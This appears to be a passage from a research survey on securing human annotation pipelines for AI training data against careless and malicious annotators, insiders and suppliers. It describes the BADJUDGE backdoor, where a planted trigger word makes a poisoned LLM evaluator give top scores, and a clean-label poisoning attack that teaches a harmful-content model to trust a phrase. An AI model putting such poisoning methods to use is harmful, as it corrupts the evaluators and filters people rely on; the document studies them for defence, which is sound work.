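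The theory calls for golden questions that have certain answers and look like the other items. To test the second requirement, the researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot replies. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were golden, and those who got both golden pairs right received a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular reply, as in an ordinary attention check.

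| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, passed | Accuracy on the other seven, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. With 45 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Someone guessing at random would also pass two questions a quarter of the time. The seven other items had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on debatable ones.

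The method of choosing the golden questions could also help an attacker. The researchers used a reward model to find the pairs with the most certain answers. An annotator who could run the same model, or a similar one, could label the clearest pairs honestly and give false labels only to closer ones. The requester could make this harder by including some less certain pairs among the golden questions, with answers that several experts had confirmed.

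### AI models as reviewers

Human reviewers are expensive, so requesters have started using AI models to decide which work people should look at. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who had to judge whether an AI assistant's messages leaked private information and explain their answers. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked every explanation and flagged those that were vague or poor. The researchers then manually reviewed annotators with many flags and removed all the work of anyone they confirmed was doing poorly.

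This covers every annotation, so annotators can't avoid review by predicting which items will be sampled. But the model mainly checks how specific and good the explanation is, so the system is better suited to catching lazy annotators than dishonest ones. A saboteur can write a specific, plausible reason for the wrong answer, and a chatbot can write one for an annotator who hasn't read the item.

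An attacker can also poison the reviewing model's own training data. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, trained a language model to score chatbot replies from 1 to 5. They planted a backdoor in 10% of its 100,000 training examples so that it would learn to give high scores to replies containing a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf". They had a second chatbot put the trigger in its replies to 80 test prompts, then compared the scores from clean and poisoned evaluators.

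The results depended on what the attacker could control. The table shows those for the "cf" trigger, along with the effect of a repair.

| What the attacker controls | Average score, clean evaluator | Average score, poisoned | Top scores given, poisoned | Average score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of training examples, as when planting pages on the web | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% | 2.38 |
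| The text and the labels, as a malicious annotator might | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% | 1.60 |
| The text, the labels and which examples to poison, as an insider might | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% | 1.62 |

For an attacker with full control, poisoning 1% of the examples was enough to produce a top score 81.2% of the time. A routine quality test might have missed the poisoning, because on replies without the trigger, the fully poisoned evaluator agreed with another model, GPT-4o-mini, 45% of the time, slightly more often than the clean evaluator. The malicious-annotator case is less realistic than it sounds, because 10% of the training data was 10,000 examples, far more than one person would normally supply.

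A supplier could get a whole batch of labels through an audit by adding the trigger to its annotators' explanations. Labels that only record a choice between two options can't contain a trigger word, but there might be room for one in the items being labelled.

Tong and colleagues' repair, called model merging, averaged the parameters of two evaluators built from the same original model, one trained to score single replies and the other to compare pairs. When the attacker had full control, merging cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini to 53.8%. Further training cut the share to 6.25% but needed data known to be clean. Showing the evaluator five worked examples left the share at 75%.

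Merging worked even though both evaluators were poisoned. Averaging probably dilutes what each learned about the trigger, and they had learned to respond to it in different tasks. Merging did not help against the weakest attack, where the average score stayed at about 2.4. These repair results cover only the "cf" trigger and 80 prompts, so they don't show whether merging would stop an attacker who had planned for it.

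### Keeping reviewers from knowing whose work they judge

A corrupt human reviewer can undermine an audit without any technical attack. A reviewer who approves a friend's false labels has a sensitivity of zero on those labels, so a larger sample doesn't help if the same person reviews all of it. Corrupt reviewers can also mark honest annotators' correct labels as wrong, which drives those annotators out much as a poisoned answer key does.

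Assigning work to reviewers at random limits the damage a corrupt reviewer can do. If one reviewer in ten approves all the saboteur's labels and the others are perfect, a random check of a bad label still catches it 90% of the time. A thousand checks would then have a 93% chance of detecting an attack that corrupts 0.3% of labels, compared with 95% if every reviewer were perfect. This protection is lost if the corrupt reviewer can choose which labels to review.

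Hiding annotators' names makes favouritism harder, and shuffling several people's work together keeps reviewers from recognising someone by their place in the queue. But a reviewer and an annotator can agree on a signal, such as an odd phrase in the explanations, which would work like the trigger in *BADJUDGE*. They can also agree on a topic, so that the reviewer approves every label about a particular company without needing to know who supplied it.

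Reviewers, like experts writing an answer key, should record their own answer before they see anyone else's. Tamber and colleagues had their annotators submit answers before seeing an AI comparison of the two messages, then let them revise. This takes reviewers more time per label. The requester can also slip labels it knows are wrong into the queue and measure how many each reviewer catches. A corrupt reviewer who can't tell whose labels these are would have to reject them to look honest, but could still approve everything on the agreed topic unless some of the planted errors were about that topic too.

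## Combining checks so that one failure is not enough

Suppose a requester runs three checks, and each one misses 20% of bad labels. If the checks fail independently, only 0.8% of bad labels get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if there is also a 10% chance that a single compromise, such as a leaked answer key or a bribed manager, defeats all three, the average share that gets through is

$$0.1+0.9\times 0.2^3\approx 10.7\%$$

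A fourth check of the same quality would lower this only to 10.1%. Cutting the chance of a shared compromise from 10% to 2% would lower it to 2.8%.

Checks can also fail together when none of them has been compromised, because some bad labels are hard for every check to spot. Suppose 80% of bad labels are obvious and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are subtle and each check misses 80% of those. Each check still misses 20% overall, but about 10% of bad labels now get past all three.

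A requester can measure this overlap by planting wrong labels and counting how many get through. If three independent checks each miss 20% of 500 planted errors, about four errors should survive all three. If 50 survive, the checks share a weakness. The test covers only the kinds of error the requester thought to plant.

Checks that share secrets, people or data can fail together, so the requester has to look at what they share. One expert may write the answer key and also review the audit sample. The golden set may also serve as the trusted set for an automatic filter. A supplier may hire the annotators and also run the first round of checks.

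### A few trusted ratings for a large crowd

Majority voting and related statistical methods fail when enough raters coordinate, because these methods only compare the raters' answers with each other. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) adds a small number of ratings by a trusted manager. In its basic model, $n$ people rate the quality of $n$ items from 0 to 1. To check labelling, the items could be finished labels, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

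A share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable. The rest can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The goal is to pick out the best share $\beta$ of the items. If each rater judges $k$ random items and the manager judges $k_0$, the theorem requires

$$k\ge\Omega\left(\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\right),\qquad k_0\ge\Omega\left(\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\right)$$

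where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". With a probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the chosen items is then at most $\epsilon$ below that of the true best set. Neither formula contains $n$, so the manager does no more work for a million raters than for a thousand.

Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a group containing a share $\alpha$ of the crowd. At most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size can exist. If 40% of raters are reliable, there are at most two, and the manager only has to rate enough items to see which group to believe. Without the manager's ratings, no method could tell which group is reliable when reliable raters are a minority, because attackers could copy the honest pattern of ratings but shuffle which items get them, making the two groups look the same.

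Finding the groups is the difficult part, because two people in a large crowd rarely rate the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues imagine a mostly empty table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. The rows of reliable raters would be nearly identical if complete, so their part of the table has a simple structure. The program fills in the table to fit the known ratings while limiting the table's overall complexity. It also lets each rater endorse only a share $\beta$ of the items. Otherwise a spammer who gave top ratings to half the items would have more influence than an honest person who approved one in ten.

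The proof requires reliable raters to make independent errors, which they would not do if they all consulted the same chatbot. It also requires them to rank items roughly as the manager would, and the requester to control who rates what. The manager rates last so that attackers can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

The method also requires far more ratings than is practical. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable, half the items are good, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Leaving out the unknown constants, the formulas give about 780 ratings for the manager and 312,500 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second requirement is probably higher than necessary. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 still lets 10% of the chosen labels be wrong, which is more than enough for a targeted attack. The manager would need over 1.6 million ratings to guarantee an error rate below 0.3%, the share that Wu and colleagues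 flipped in their preference attack.

The theorem is still a useful design guide. It shows that a small amount of trusted work can overcome even a dishonest majority, provided the trusted person really is trustworthy and acts after everyone else.

### Reviewers who check reviewers

A requester with thousands of annotators can't check enough of each person's work to keep all of them careful. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) shows that the number of direct checks needed grows in proportion to the number of annotators. It proposes a hierarchy instead, with a trusted supervisor at the top and everyone else in levels below.

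Each worker redoes one task from each person directly below them, and anyone whose answer differs from their superior's is penalized. Reviewing looks the same as ordinary work, so people don't know which of their tasks others share. If each person has ten people directly below them and there are four levels under the supervisor, the hierarchy holds 11,110 workers (10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000), and the supervisor does ten tasks. A fifth level would add 100,000 workers without adding to the supervisor's work.

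One might expect standards to slip at each level, since fallible people are judging other fallible people. de Alfaro and colleagues prove that they need not if the penalty $C$ is large enough:

$$C\ge\frac{-f'(\varepsilon)\,k}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tasks per person, $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $-f'(\varepsilon)$ is the extra effort it takes to reduce errors slightly below that rate. A perfect supervisor who checked everyone would need a penalty of just over $-f'(\varepsilon)k$. The penalty must be a quarter larger if it relies on reviewers who are wrong up to 10% of the time, and five times as large if they are wrong up to 40% of the time. The depth of the hierarchy does not affect the penalty. A requester may still struggle to collect it, because a requester can usually withhold only pay that it still owes.

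Workers need to know which level they are on. Suppose nobody knows their level and everyone always answers "safe". In the hierarchy of 11,110, the supervisor checks only ten people, so an honest worker who answers "unsafe" will almost certainly be reviewed by someone who answered "safe" and be penalized. Once people know their levels, the top ten have a reason to be honest because the supervisor checks them. The next hundred then have a reason because those ten do, and so on down. De Alfaro and colleagues advise against revealing who reviews whom, because people might then contact each other and agree on answers.

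This design deals with laziness and with workers all agreeing to give one easy answer. It assumes that tasks have objectively correct answers and that workers are rational and care about the penalty, but a saboteur may accept the penalty. If someone in the top row lies about a topic that makes up 1% of their work, the one task they share with the supervisor has only a 1% chance of covering it. That person has 1,110 workers below them, and the ten directly below would lose money for labelling the topic correctly.

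De Alfaro and colleagues warn that workers can identify gold questions by comparing their tasks, and the hierarchy is also open to this pooling attack. In the basic hierarchy, ordinary tasks go to one person each, so a task that two people have seen must be a check. Giving every task to several people makes the checks harder to spot, but it costs more.

### Watching how people work

While gold questions, votes and audits examine the answers, behavioural checks examine how people produced them, which gives the requester evidence that doesn't depend on the answer key. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features* (2021), Pei, Yang and colleagues recorded mouse movements, clicks, key presses and timing for each answer. Earlier systems had mostly analysed behaviour over whole pages, which can miss a person who answers the first few questions carefully and uses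 a tool to fill in the rest.

In the first experiment, 258 people drew boxes around objects in 200 images. A program learned to predict from their behaviour and image features whether the boxes were better or worse than average. Slow mouse movement near the start and end of a box suggested a better one. In the second experiment, 427 people chose the emotion behind each line of a dialogue. This time the program used a fixed rule, flagging any answer that took less than half a second and involved no click, key press or selection of a button. The researchers then inspected 400 of these answers by hand.

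| What the program judged | Accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A single box | 70.0% | 60.8% |
| All the boxes one person drew on an image | 83.4% | 66.3% |
| Whether someone entered an emotion label suspiciously | 90.0% | 53.0% |

The rule flagged 54.9% of the 49,395 emotion labels. In one case, someone right-clicked and "neutral" appeared for all 14 lines within a tenth of a second. About 35% of the completed dialogues mixed suspicious and normal answers, so rejecting whole dialogues would have discarded good work.

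These results are encouraging for catching careless work, but they are weak evidence about sabotage because the participants had no particular reason to disguise their behaviour. The study's "malicious" workers are people who seem to want money for as little time as possible. In a later talk, *Security Protection and Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Pei and Yue (2022) use the word for people who give wrong answers on purpose. Someone like that can read each item, move the mouse normally and choose the wrong answer. Westwood's survey agent imitated mouse movements and typing, so a program could do the same.

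The box-quality program is also less independent than it looks, because it learns from images with known correct boxes. Forty images were enough to train it almost as well as 160. But if the requester took those images from the golden set, one corrupted answer key could affect both checks.

### One pipeline and three attackers

The threat catalogue AATMF recommends combining defences against golden-set poisoning and related attacks. It rates three of them "high": independently verified gold sets, redundant labels with robust ways of combining them, and trust scores for annotators. It rates controls on collusion and fake accounts only "medium". Aizen and Shemesh (2026), in *About · the framework & the group*, describe the catalogue's makers as a small, independent research group. The entry lists the ratings without test results, so they are best read as expert opinion.

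One of its detection rules shows how a shared reference can cause errors. The rule looks for annotators who agree closely with each other but not with the gold answers, so if an insider has poisoned those answers, it will flag the honest annotators.

The pipeline below combines these ideas for an invented job. The requester wants 100,000 messages marked harmful or harmless, split evenly across ten topics. There are 1,000 annotators, who are right 95% of the time when honest.

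| Stage | What the requester does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Records who supplied each message | Accurate source records |
| Gold test | Has two experts write 200 answers separately, 20 per topic, and requires annotators to score 90% | The experts, and the secrecy of the questions |
| Voting | Sends each message to five annotators at random and takes the majority answer | Annotators who work separately |
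| Behaviour log | Flags answers entered too fast or without normal clicks | Behaviour that attackers don't imitate |
| Audit | Locks all the labels, then has separate reviewers check 50 random ones per topic | The reviewers, and a fair draw |

The audit comes last, like the manager's ratings in Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem. A trusted expert also redoes one label from each of ten reviewers, as in the hierarchy. Assume the reviewers recognise 80% of wrong labels and never reject a correct one. If they find two errors in a topic, the requester inspects the whole topic.

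Suppose 200 annotators agree to mislabel every message on one topic. If they also mislabeled that topic in the gold test, they would average 85.5% and almost all would fail. But they can identify the gold questions by comparing which messages they have seen. Each ordinary message goes to five people, while every annotator sees all 200 gold questions, so any message that six of them have seen must be gold. They answer those correctly and pass. To keep them from identifying gold questions this way, the requester would need about 40,000 of them.

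The group works at a normal speed, so the behaviour log does not reveal the attack. Voting helps more, but with a fifth of the votes, and helped by some honest mistakes, the group still gets the wrong label onto about 930 of the topic's 10,000 messages, compared with about 12 if everyone were honest. The audit then finds at least two errors about 90% of the time. It would find that many in a topic with no attack only about once in 1,000 audits.

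The group is less likely to be caught if it targets fewer messages. If it mislabels only 1,000 messages about one company within the topic, about 93 of them end up with wrong labels, and the audit flags a problem only about 6% of the time. A filter that models each annotator separately, like Dawson and Polikar's, might detect that 200 people label that company's messages differently, but nobody appears to have tested it on an attack this selective.

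An insider who can edit the answer key has 200 accomplices among the annotators. The accomplices mislabel every message on one topic and don't know which questions are gold. The insider flips the answers to 12 of the 20 gold questions on that topic. As in the earlier example of a poisoned key, about 88% of the accomplices then pass but only about 48% of the honest annotators do, so the accomplices make up 31% of those who remain.

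That one edit weakens both the gold test and the vote. The gold test admits the accomplices and removes over 400 honest people, which gives the accomplices a larger share of the vote. About 23% of the topic's labels are wrong.

The requester has two good chances to stop this. Two experts wrote the key separately, so comparing the final version with each expert's copy would expose the changes. If nobody does that, the audit is almost certain to reveal the problem, because the reviewers don't use the key. But the requester can lose both chances if the insider also chooses the reviewers, or if the reviewers treat the key as the correct standard. Keeping the key and the audit under different managers takes little effort and probably protects this pipeline more than another check would.

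A supplier that provides 5,000 of the messages attempts a clean-label attack. It includes 300 harmless messages that all contain the same unusual phrase, hoping the model will learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safety. A scammer could then add the phrase to scam messages to get them past the model. Whether 300 messages would be enough depends on the model and the rest of the data.

Annotators are right to mark these messages harmless, so the four stages after intake find no errors, and adding more checks on the labels would not help.

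Only the intake stage offers any protection. The source records could show that a phrase appears in just one supplier's messages, but only if someone looks for it. The requester could also train one model with that supplier's messages and one without, then compare how they treat new messages. It would be safer for the requester to collect the messages itself, but it may have hired the supplier to do that.

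### What the layers cost

Labelling each message once would take 100,000 labels. The pipeline needs 500,000 labels for voting, 200,000 answers to gold questions, and 910 judgements from experts and reviewers. If each judgement costs ten times as much as an ordinary label, the total is about seven times the cost of unchecked labels. These judgements account for only about 1% of that total, so a requester could double the audit for much less than the cost of a sixth vote on each message.

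Honest people also pay. Suppose each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of honest annotators. How many lose their work depends on how the requester combines the results:

| Rule | Honest annotators rejected | Bad annotators missed, if each check misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reject anyone who fails one check | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Reject only those who fail two or more | 0.7% | 10.4% |

A requester can avoid some of this trade-off by taking a closer look after a single failure instead of treating it as grounds for dismissal. A closer look is especially important for behavioural flags. Pei and colleagues inspected 200 flagged answers and found that 14 were legitimate. Some efficient workers had used a tool to fill in a default answer and then corrected it where necessary. At that rate, about 1,900 of all the flagged labels would have been legitimate.

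Behavioural checks also require surveillance. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the American company that runs the labelling platform Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), over 900,000 freelancers work through Outlier on tasks such as comparing chatbot answers and writing prompts. noyb objects to what it calls invasive tracking and to biometric checks that people must pass to earn money.

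The complaints went to regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). They also allege that Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for their own data, and that its trackers passed details to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor activity and keyboard input (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026).

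Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says it discloses its practices, obtains consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo reported them.

Cursor and keyboard records are the same kind of data that Pei and colleagues used to judge quality, so a ruling against Scale AI could affect how requesters run these checks in Europe. But quality control doesn't require sending the data to advertising companies, and doing so may weaken security. If a tracking tool records what is on the page, an outside company gets copies of the gold questions.

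In the worked example, the behaviour log stopped none of the three attackers. It would catch people who answer questions without reading them, who are probably far more common than saboteurs. But a requester worried mainly about deliberate attacks would benefit more from separate reviewers and better source records, neither of which requires recording keystrokes.

### Testing the whole design

No published study appears to have tested a complete pipeline like this against an attacker who knows every layer. The closest work is a proof by Steinhardt and colleagues, which allows attackers to know how the honest raters behave. It covers one layer, assumes the manager is honest, and was published without a trial on real annotators. De Alfaro and colleagues also give proofs, which apply to workers who respond to penalties. Pei and colleagues used real workers but no attackers trying to evade the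 behavioural checks.

Researchers have tested some individual layers against informed attackers. Koh and colleagues designed poisoned data to evade specific filters, and Zeng and colleagues attacked their own method for choosing a trusted set. Those experiments can't show what happens when a weakness in one layer damages the next, as the edited key damages the vote.

A requester could run such a test on a job whose correct labels it already knows. It would give a hired team the full design and a fifth of the accounts. In a separate round, it would also let the team edit the key or supply some of the items. The team would choose its own targets, and the requester would count the false labels that reached the finished dataset and the honest annotators that the checks rejected. In a clean-label attack the finished labels would all be correct, so the requester would also have to train a model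 on them and test it.
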